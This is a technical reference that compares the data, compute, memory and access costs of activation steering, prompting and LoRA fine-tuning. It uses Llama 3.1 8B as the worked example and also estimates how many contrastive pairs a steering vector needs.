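# What steering, prompting and fine-tuning cost in data, compute and deployment

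## What each method changes and where its costs fall

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers often want such a model to answer briefly, refuse certain requests or keep to a company's tone. Prompting does this by adding text to the model's input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which changes its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Activation steering, or steering for short, edits the intermediate values that the network computes while it runs, without changing the input or the weights. The term behaviour control covers any lasting change to a model's responses made by any of these methods.

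Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, class steering, prompting and fine-tuning as ways of adapting a model. They observe that researchers have mostly compared steering with other steering methods or with prompts, and only rarely with fine-tuning. In the blog post *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) objected that many papers call steering very cheap without properly supporting the claim. Costs are hard to compare partly because they arise at different times. A developer can write a prompt in an hour, but the model then has to process it with every request. A fine-tuned model needs a training run first but may require nothing extra afterwards.

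### How a transformer answers a request

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Modular's *how does llm inference work* describes a typical layer as having an attention mechanism, which mixes information across tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token.

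Attention lets earlier text influence later text. For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the current activation. A token attends only to what came before it, so its key and value don't change as the text grows, and the server can store them in the KV cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model.

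With a KV cache, a request runs in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. This fills the cache and, as *Framing LLM Inference* points out, produces the scores from which the software picks the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the remaining tokens one at a time. It cannot run in parallel within one answer because each token depends on the one before. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prefill as one pass through the model and decode as one sequential pass per generated token. Since the first token comes from prefill, a 300-token answer takes one pass over the prompt and 299 single-token passes.

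### What a prompt, an adapter and a vector change

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text in every request. If it also contains worked examples of the desired behaviour, it is a few-shot prompt. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The model processes the prompt's tokens during prefill, like any others, and computes keys and values for them at every layer, which the answer's tokens attend to. The developer can undo the prompt's effect by deleting the text. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting as highly efficient in data and compute, but say that results depend on the phrasing and the order of the examples.

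Full fine-tuning updates every weight and yields a second model as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller change. Take a weight matrix *W*₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, which turns an input *x* into *W*₀*x*. LoRA freezes *W*₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices beside it:

*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The method relies on the hypothesis that a low-rank product can express the weight change a new task requires. Hu and colleagues found a rank of one or two sufficient in some tests on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

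The pair of matrices is a LoRA adapter, which the developer can merge into the model or keep separate. Merging adds *BA* to *W*₀ and gives an ordinary set of weights that runs at the original speed, but it makes requests for different adapters hard to process in the same batch. Keeping the adapter separate adds a little work to each pass but lets one copy of the model serve several adapters.

Steering usually adds a vector that captures a concept's direction among the activations to specific layers during generation. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength of the shift. One simple way to compute *v* uses contrastive pairs, texts that do and do not show the target behaviour. The developer runs the model on both sets and subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones,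 which gives a difference of means. Every layer above the chosen one computes from the shifted activation, so the shift also affects the keys and values that those layers write to the cache. Setting α to zero restores the original model for later requests.

### Five costs

Ostermann and colleagues judge methods by data efficiency and compute efficiency, and they group training cost, memory and runtime overhead under compute efficiency. Someone drawing up a budget has to separate these, because training is a one-time expense while runtime overhead recurs with every request.

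Examples are the texts that somebody must write, collect or generate before building can start. Build compute is the processing that turns those examples into a vector or an adapter; a handwritten prompt needs none. Tuning and testing covers the search for a wording, layer, strength or rank that works, and the checks that the control has not damaged anything else. These three make up the setup cost.

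Running cost is the computation, memory or delay that a control adds to each request. Small amounts are easy to overlook, but at one million requests a month, a hundredth of a cent per request comes to $100 a month. Storage per variant matters once a developer serves several behaviours from one base model, for instance one per customer. Hu and colleagues calculated this for GPT-3, whose weights took up 350 GB. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need about 35 TB, while one base model with a hundred of their 35 MB adapters would need about 354 GB.

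### The reference model and workload

The cost calculations use Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. It is old and small by the standards of 2026, but its dimensions are public and the same formulas apply to other models of its general design. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 8 billion parameters (weights), a context of 128,000 tokens and grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the model 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a dimension of 128 for each head, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a 2-byte number format for the weights.

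These figures are consistent. Each layer has 41.9 million weights in its attention matrices and 176.2 million in its feed-forward matrices, so the 32 layers have 6.98 billion. The tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores add 1.05 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion weights, or 16.1 GB at 2 bytes each.

The reference request has a system prompt of 1,000 tokens, a question of 300 tokens and an answer of 300 tokens. The system prompt is about 750 words, long enough for a detailed policy or several worked examples. At one million requests a month, the model processes one billion tokens of system prompt and 300 million tokens of questions, and generates 300 million tokens of answers.

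### How large each control is

A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers, matching the model's width, and takes up 8,192 bytes. Separate vectors for all 32 layers take up 262 KB in total.

An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which matrices it modifies. For a matrix that takes *m* inputs to *n* outputs, *A* and *B* together hold *r*(*m* + *n*) numbers. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has seven such matrices. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, the key and value matrices connect 4,096 to 1,024, and the three feed-forward matrices connect 4,096 and 14,336. An appendix to *Turbo Connection* (2026) adds these up for the same model:

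4*r*(4,096) + 2*r*(4,096 + 1,024) + 3*r*(4,096 + 14,336) = 81,920*r*

At rank 16 and over 32 layers, the sum is 41,943,040 numbers, or 83.9 MB. This matches the 41.94 million parameters of the rank-16 adapter that *L1RA* (2025) used on Llama 3 8B. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) states that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have identical architectures. The adapter is about half a percent of the size of the model's weights, and halving the rank halves the adapter's size. Restricting the rank-16 adapter to the query and value matrices, as Hu and colleagues did for their 35 MB figure, cuts it to 13.6 MB.

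A prompt takes up memory through its KV cache. For each token, every layer stores one key and one value for each key-value head:

2 × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 32 layers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A 1,000-token system prompt therefore takes up 131 MB in the key-value cache. The Llama Team chose 8 key-value heads partly to shrink this cache, which would be four times as large with a key-value head for each of the 32 attention heads. Wu's post has a similar formula, but the percentages he calculates assume a single head of dimension 64, which gives 4,096 stored numbers per token. Llama 3.1 8B stores 65,536 per token, so his estimates of the memory a prompt needs are far too low for this model.

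| Control on Llama 3.1 8B | Numbers held | Size at 2 bytes a number |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | 4,096 | 8.2 KB |
| Steering vectors, all 32 layers | 131,072 | 262 KB |
| Rank-16 adapter, query and value matrices | 6.8 million | 13.6 MB |
| Rank-16 adapter, all linear layers | 41.9 million | 83.9 MB |
| KV cache of a 1,000-token prompt | 65.5 million | 131 MB |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | 8.03 billion | 16.1 GB |

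The prompt in this table is one of the largest controls to hold on a GPU, but one of the smallest to store. The developer must keep vectors, adapters and fine-tuned copies as files, whereas the server can discard a prompt's KV cache and rebuild it from the text. The Llama Team measured 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so the text takes only about 4 KB on disk, half as much as the one-layer vector.

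### Two rules for counting computation

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Nearly all the work is multiplying activations by weight matrices, which uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition for each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count for the forward pass, the run from input to output. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, in both prefill and decode. The reference request has 1,600 tokens in total, so it takes about 25.6 trillion operations.

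Training all the weights takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. The forward pass accounts for 2 of them. Training then works backwards through the layers to find how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and this backward pass needs two matrix products where the forward pass needed one. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, derives them from the chain rule. If a layer multiplies inputs *X* by weights *W* to get *Y*, and *G* is the gradient of the error with respect to *Y*, then:

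- the gradient for the weights is *X*ᵀ*G*, which tells the training software how to update *W*;
- the gradient for the inputs is *GW*ᵀ, which the layer below needs for its own calculation.

For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass computes two that each take the same number of operations, so it adds 4 operations per parameter. For the reference model, the forward and backward passes together take 48 billion operations per training token. One full training pass over a million tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as 1,875 reference requests. LoRA avoids most of the weight-gradient computation because frozen matrices need no update, but it still has to pass gradients back through them.

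Both rules are approximations. They count the lookup of a token's vector, which involves no multiplication, so a stricter count for Llama 3.1 8B is about 15 billion operations per token. They also leave out the comparison of queries with keys and the weighting of values, which take more operations as the text gets longer. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, these steps add 0.42 billion operations per token at 1,600 tokens, under 3% of the total, and would match the other 15 billion only at a context of about 57,000 tokens.

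Operation counts do not translate directly into time, because a chip must fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply by them. How To Scale Your Model puts the break-even point on Google's TPU v5e at 240 tokens per fetch. With fewer tokens, the arithmetic units wait for data. Prefill of a 1,300-token prompt is well above this threshold. Decode for a single request handles one token per fetch, so servers group many requests to share each fetch, and an output token usually takes more machine time than a prompt token with the same operation count.

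## Which methods your access to the model allows

A developer can use only the methods that the model's host permits. Prompting requires only a way to send text. Fine-tuning requires computing gradients and storing the changed weights, both of which a host can do for a customer. Steering requires access to the model's activations, both to read them when building the steering vector and to change them when applying the vector as the model answers.

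Most developers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their program send requests to the model on someone else's servers. The most restricted APIs only exchange text. The company that trained the model, by contrast, can read and change everything in it.

### Text-only APIs

With a text-only API, the developer can write a system prompt, add worked examples and send both with every request. The developer keeps this text and can move it to another provider, although another model may respond to it differently. OpenAI is shutting down its server-side storage of reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and tells customers to move the text into their own application code.

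With only API access, you can't fine-tune the model because the backward pass runs through the weights, which the provider keeps. You also can't steer it, because the API neither returns activations nor accepts changes to them. Sean Goedecke points out in a blog post that only OpenAI could identify or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5.

A one-layer steering vector takes up only a few kilobytes, so a program could easily attach one to each request, but the provider would have to build a way to accept it. A vector made on an open model would not help with a closed one, because it describes a direction in the open model's activations. The closed model has learned different directions and may have a different width.

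### APIs with managed fine-tuning

In managed fine-tuning, the developer uploads a file of examples, and the provider trains the model and runs the result. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists only a few settings for the developer: the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the trained numbers. Google recommends using the defaults for the first job. The developer receives an endpoint, an address where programs can send requests to the tuned model.

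Google Cloud offers three kinds of training for its Gemini models. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of the desired answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers, and the customer's scoring function rewards the better ones. None of the three gives the customer weights or activations, so steering is impossible.

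#### OpenAI

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

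OpenAI already offered few models for fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains either model at the last opportunity can use the result for little more than a week.

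#### Google

Google is still extending its fine-tuning service. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the supported models.

The newest models may not support fine-tuning at first. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to all its cloud customers in November 2026, but tuning is not among the many features listed in the release notes. Customers faced a similar delay with Gemini 3. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a user of Google's developer forum described running a production service on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June 2026, and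 the user could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model to replace it.

Tuned models also cost more to use. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for requests to a tuned model. For customers who reserve capacity in advance, it deducts more from the reservation for a tuned Gemini 3 model than for the base model. Google does not publish Gemini's dimensions, but an adapter is usually tiny compared with the model's weights, so its extra arithmetic is unlikely to explain the 50% surcharge.

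#### Amazon and Claude

The only managed way to fine-tune one of Anthropic's Claude models was through Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several companies. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced this option in November of that year and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model open to fine-tuning, and only in the us-west-2 region.

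By then the entry was out of date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku became a "Legacy" model in that region on 10 March 2026, and customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. AWS removed the model from the region on 10 September. Unless AWS has added another Claude model since July, there is no longer a managed way to fine-tune Claude.

The same rule has closed Llama fine-tuning on Bedrock. AWS retired the Llama 3.2 models in July 2026 and moved Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, including the reference model, to Legacy on 30 September. Of the text models on the July list, only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro are still open to new fine-tuning jobs. Among these three companies' closed models, new customers can therefore fine-tune only some Gemini models and Amazon's Nova models.

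### Hosted training on open weights

Some companies train open models for customers who have no GPUs. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, trains LoRA adapters, for example. The customer's program selects the training data and calls Tinker to run the forward and backward passes, which gives the customer more control than uploading a file to a managed service. The customer can also download the trained adapter and run it elsewhere.

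Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters, with training prices from well under a dollar to $32 per million tokens. Thinking Machines retired its Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in June 2026, and Qwen3-8B is the closest replacement in size. The company's separate service for running models without managing GPUs is still in beta and covers only three models, all from its Inkling family. A customer who deploys an adapter for any other model may therefore need a second host.

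Tinker does not appear to offer steering. Thinking Machines' price list for Tinker covers processing prompts, generating tokens and running training passes, but not reading or changing activations. To steer one of the listed models, a developer would have to run its open weights elsewhere.

Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes full fine-tuning as well as LoRA for models such as Llama 3.1. It also covers distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Customers with only a text API can use distillation too, if the provider's terms permit it. They can collect answers from a well-prompted closed model and fine-tune an open one to reproduce them.

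A LoRA adapter can also imitate a steering vector to some extent. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *Ax* is a single number, so the adapter always adds the same vector *B*, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. If *Ax* were the same for every token, the adapter would add a fixed vector to the output of the matrix it modifies, as steering does at a layer. On a host that accepts adapters made elsewhere, a developer could use this in place of write access to activations, but would still need read access to a copy of the model to find the right direction.

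### Hosted steering

In December 2024 Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, launched Ember, which it called the first hosted API for this kind of work. Ember ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations with a few features from a large dictionary. A feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as conciseness, and strengthening it steers the model towards that concept.

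Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains how a customer used the service:

1. The customer described the behaviour in words, searched the features by meaning, or supplied two sets of conversations for Ember to compare.
2. Ember identified relevant features, and either Ember or the customer set their strengths.
3. The customer's program attached these settings to an ordinary chat request, and Ember applied them while the model generated its answer.

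The settings could include conditions, as in one example where the customer told Ember to stop generating if features related to pirates rose above 0.75. Customers could also read which features were active at each token. In the documented steps, however, they chose from features that Goodfire had already found and did not upload their own vectors.

With Ember, Goodfire showed that a host can offer steering through an ordinary API without releasing the weights. The company has since shifted its attention to a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* offers access to Silico on request and addresses companies that train or fine-tune their own models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives an enterprise price of $1,000 per seat per month.

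Ember's status is less clear. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an October 2026 profile, reports that the company is consolidating its interpretability work into Silico. The profile still lists the Ember API, but API Evangelist compiles its profiles from public documents, so the listing is weak evidence that new customers can sign up. A developer should confirm with Goodfire that they can get access before planning a deployment around Ember.

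### Open weights on the developer's own GPUs

A developer who runs an open model can use every method in this reference, even on rented GPUs, as long as they control the software on them. That software can copy an activation as it leaves a layer (read access) or add a vector to it before the next layer starts (write access). Production inference engines, the programs that schedule and batch requests on GPUs, differ in how well they support these operations.

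The finance software company Ramp built a public demonstration of steering. In one example, a model steered towards expense management and an unsteered copy answer the same question about temperature fluctuation. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026), Ramp started with Qwen 2.5 7B, found it unstable and too limited, and switched to Gemma 3 27B. It runs the model on GPUs rented from Modal, a cloud company that starts and stops them as demand changes.

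Even read access takes engineering work on the largest models. In a post on interpretability infrastructure at frontier scale, Goodfire considers collecting activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about a year. Goodfire needed tens of thousands of tokens per second, so it modified SGLang, an open-source inference engine. The methods that make such engines fast also make activations harder to extract. A single steering vector requires far less data. Processing 200 texts of 100 tokens each would take 200 seconds even at 100 tokens per second.

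### The company that trained the model

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have this full access to their own closed models, and they can also repeat earlier stages of training. They could steer these models for their customers, but Goedecke writes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic studies steering mainly for interpretability and safety, and trains a model when it wants a particular behaviour. This is one outsider's impression, but cost also favours training. A large provider can spread the cost of one training run over a vast number of requests, and a behaviour trained into the weights adds no computation to each request.

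| Level of access | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | Yes | No | No |
| API with managed fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, for models the host selects | No |
| Hosted training on open weights | Yes | LoRA; full fine-tuning at some hosts | Not listed for Tinker |
| Hosted steering (Ember) | Yes | No training in its documented steps | Yes, through the host's features; current availability unclear |
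| Open weights on own or rented GPUs | Yes | Yes, within the GPUs' memory | Yes |
| Company that trained the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What moving to open weights costs

For most developers, steering means switching to an open model and operating GPUs with enough memory to hold all its weights. Many large open models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights.

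The table below applies the reference model's 2-byte format to four models from Thinking Machines' list. It assumes GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, the capacity of Nvidia's widely used H100.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Size of weights | GPUs to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 |
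| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | 234 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 1.5 TB | 19 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 70 |

GPT-OSS-120B needs less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 8B but almost fifteen times the memory. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut Kimi-K3.1-Pro's weights to 1.4 TB, which would take 18 GPUs to hold. All these GPU counts are minimums because the KV cache also needs memory. Each 1,600-token reference request in progress adds 210 MB for Llama 3.1 8B.

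An API customer pays only for the tokens a request uses, while a developer with dedicated GPUs pays for the GPUs around the clock, so low or uneven traffic makes each request expensive. Renting GPUs on demand, as Ramp does, reduces the cost of idle time, but requests that arrive while the GPUs are off must wait for the model to load. The developer also has to update the software, watch for failures and add capacity when traffic grows.

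The open model may also be worse at the task. Goedecke argues that until very recently no open model was strong enough to make steering worthwhile. Ramp moved from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the smallest open models, which are the cheapest to run, may be inadequate even for a demonstration. The gap depends on the task. A developer can measure it before renting GPUs by sending the same prompt and test questions to a closed model and a hosted copy of the open one.

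## How many examples a steering vector needs

A difference of means usually needs about 100 to 200 contrastive pairs. For some behaviours a few dozen are enough, and for others no number of pairs gives a useful vector. The number needed depends mostly on how much the pairs differ from one another, so a developer can estimate it from a small pilot set.

### Computing the vector

*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the difference of means the most established way to build a steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta. One of them is a preference for quick rewards, where a typical question offers $10 now or $100 after a week, as options A and B. The procedure has four steps:

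1. Write the question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter after a chosen layer (Braun used layer 13).
3. Subtract the negative activation from the positive one.
4. Repeat this for every question and average the differences.

For *N* pairs with activations *h*⁺ and *h*⁻, the vector is:

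*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

Averaging each side first and then subtracting gives the same vector as subtracting within each pair and then averaging, so the order of the texts within each side has no effect. Using the same questions on both sides helps, because whatever a question's topic adds to the activation is then similar on both sides and mostly cancels out. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), a common fallback when no matched texts exist is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples that show the behaviour.

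### Why a few dozen pairs can be enough

Each pair's difference contains a part that the behaviour produces in every pair and a part specific to that pair. Averaging keeps the shared part, while the specific parts partly cancel. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the variance of a difference of means falls in proportion to 1/*N* when one side has *N* random examples and the other side stays fixed. The variance of an average of *N* independent differences also falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

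Suppose the true average difference has a length of 10, and individual differences typically lie 20 away from it. The vector's error is then about 20 with one pair, 4 with 25 pairs and 2 with 100 pairs. If individual differences lie 40 away instead, reducing the error to 2 takes 400 pairs.

The direction of the vector matters more than its length, since the developer sets the strength separately. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. With thousands of dimensions, random error usually lies almost entirely at right angles to the true vector, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle. For a true vector of length *m* and a scatter of σ around it, this gives:

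cosine with the true direction ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²/(*Nm*²))

The table applies the formula to a true vector of length 10.

| Scatter of the differences | Average cosine between two differences | Pairs for a cosine of 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 17 | 37 | 197 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 68 | 148 | 788 |

The developer can use the second column to plan how many pairs to collect. They first compute the cosine between every two differences in a pilot set of 20 pairs, then average the results. An average of 0.2 suggests that about 37 pairs will bring the vector to 0.95. Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate, especially when the average is close to zero.

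### Measured convergence

Braun tested how quickly real steering vectors converge as pairs are added. For each of the 36 behaviours, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The rate varied noticeably, and behaviours that responded well to steering generally converged faster. Braun used 250 pairs per vector in his other experiments.

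These cosines slightly overstate accuracy, because each subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. By the formula above, a behaviour that just reaches 0.95 at 150 pairs has a scatter about five times the length of its average difference. Its cosine with the true direction would be about 0.93, and even the 500-pair reference would reach 0.98. The correction is small, but it means that it is not worth adding pairs to gain the last few hundredths in Braun's curves.

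A stable vector may still steer badly, so it helps to measure the model's answers too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *VSPO* for a vector that makes explanations more expert or more elementary. VSPO is a training method that uses a steering vector to produce varied answers for the model to learn from. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and another language model scored each explanation from 0 (elementary) to 100 (expert).

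The expertise score rose quickly with the number of pairs and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues place the rapid rise within the first 100 to 150 pairs in their plot's caption, but within the first 20 to 50 in the accompanying text. They built their vectors from 200 pairs, which is beyond the rapid rise by either account. They plotted only one behaviour and had already filtered the pairs for a strong contrast, so a vector built from unfiltered pairs may need more of them.

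Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered the reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15, using 100 positive and 100 negative examples for each of 50 behaviours. When they varied the number of examples, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while larger sets allowed stronger steering before the answers deteriorated. They plot this result for a single persona, a vegan.

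Sampling error could plausibly explain this. Increasing the strength also multiplies the vector's error, so an inaccurate vector pushes the model further in irrelevant directions. Error also makes the vector longer, which fits Bas and Novak's observation that the raw difference between the two sides shrank as they added examples. Part of their result may therefore come from small sets producing longer vectors, which push harder at the same nominal strength. Scaling all vectors to the same length before comparing them would remove this effect.

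### From one example to a thousand

The earliest version of the method, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023 as activation addition, used a single pair of contrasting prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how the developer runs both prompts, subtracts one's activations from the other's at one layer, and adds the result at one token position during generation. The successor to activation addition, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences over many pairs and adds the vector at every position.

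By this formula, the vector from a single pair has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction if the scatter equals the length of the average difference. If the scatter is four times that length, the cosine is only 0.24, and most of the vector reflects the particular wording of the two prompts. A single pair can be enough for a quick experiment if the two prompts isolate the behaviour cleanly.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) also used only one example, but they optimized the vector instead of subtracting activations. This method starts from an arbitrary vector and adjusts it over repeated forward and backward passes to make the desired answer more likely, while the model's weights stay frozen.

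Optimizing a steering vector takes fewer examples than computing a difference of means but, unlike that method, requires gradients. It can also overfit, because many different vectors can make one particular answer likely, and some of them won't produce the behaviour on other prompts. The developer therefore still needs a varied set of test prompts, even if only one example goes into the vector.

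At the other extreme, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,000 pairs for each of seven tasks, including commonsense questions, arithmetic problems and detoxification. On Gemma 2 9B, 300 to 500 pairs gave about the same accuracy as 1,000. The method counts how often each number in the activations is higher in the positive text than in the negative one, then steers only the most consistent numbers, at most 100 of them. Choosing these from a very large set of candidates may well take more data than computing a difference of means, so 300 to 500 pairs is a poor guide to what an ordinary steering vector needs.

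### Faults that more pairs leave in place

More pairs reduce random error, but they don't help if the behaviour has no single direction. If half the differences point north and half point east, their average points north-east, which matches none of the examples. A thousand more pairs would only make the estimate of that direction more precise.

Braun found signs of this in the behaviours that were hardest to steer by measuring the cosine between each pair's difference and the finished vector. The cosines were high for the six most steerable behaviours, but for the six least steerable the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. When the differences agreed less, steering tended to be weaker, and the vector tended to push the model away from the behaviour on more prompts. The vector was also much shorter than the typical individual difference, because differences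 that point in many directions cancel.

Random scatter also lowers the cosines, so low agreement alone doesn't prove that the behaviour lacks a shared direction. To check, the developer can split the pairs by topic or type of situation and build a vector from each group. With enough pairs in each group, the scatter averages out, and the vectors agree if the behaviour has a shared direction. If they still point in different directions, the behaviour probably needs several vectors or a different method.

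Another check is to project all the activations onto the line between the two averages and see whether the positive and negative examples overlap. Braun divided the gap between the averages by the spread within each side, and found that a higher ratio predicted better steering. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the gap and steering success across their 50 behaviours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because they didn't divide the gap by the spread, and the two sides can overlap despite a large gap if the examples on each side vary even more. The studies also used different models and tests. Braun measured the model's preference between two answer options, while Bas and Novak had a judge model score full answers. It makes sense for a developer to use the ratio rather than the raw gap, and to test the vector in either case.

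The type of behaviour also matters. With the same amount of data for each, Bas and Novak's vectors scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 from prompting the same model. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, the vectors scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but struggles to supply biographical knowledge that the context has not brought up.

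Pairs can also differ in something besides the behaviour. If the answer that shows the behaviour is always option B, the vector will partly encode the letter B. Because every pair has the same flaw, the differences agree, so the vector converges quickly and the pilot estimate looks excellent. Bas and Novak cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that such spurious biases contribute substantially to steering's effect on individual inputs.

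To find this fault, the developer has to compare the two sides on everything that should be equal, such as answer letters, length, topic and formatting. Where the sides differ, the developer can rebalance the pairs, for instance by making B the positive answer in only half of them. Another check is to build one vector from the pairs where A is positive and another from the pairs where B is. If the letter has no influence, the two vectors should point in nearly the same direction.

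Some differences between the contrasting examples are hard to separate from the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked for expert explanations that skip routine steps and elementary ones that spell out every step, so their vector probably encodes length as well as expertise. The format of the examples also affects the vector. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The vectors had clearly different directions but performed about equally well on average. Agreement with a reference vector therefore shows only that a vector is stable for one format, and two quite different vectors may both be usable.

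### Who writes the pairs

Writing the pairs by hand gives people the most control over what differs between the two sides. Assuming a realistic three minutes per pair, 200 pairs take ten hours.

Existing datasets save most of this work when the behaviour resembles a task that someone has already labelled. Feng and colleagues paired each question's correct answer with an incorrect one. For some tasks they chose the incorrect answer closest in meaning to the correct one, which keeps unrelated differences small. For general answer quality, they paired responses that people had preferred with lower-quality responses to the same prompt. Braun also used an existing collection of questions, which its creators had generated with a language model.

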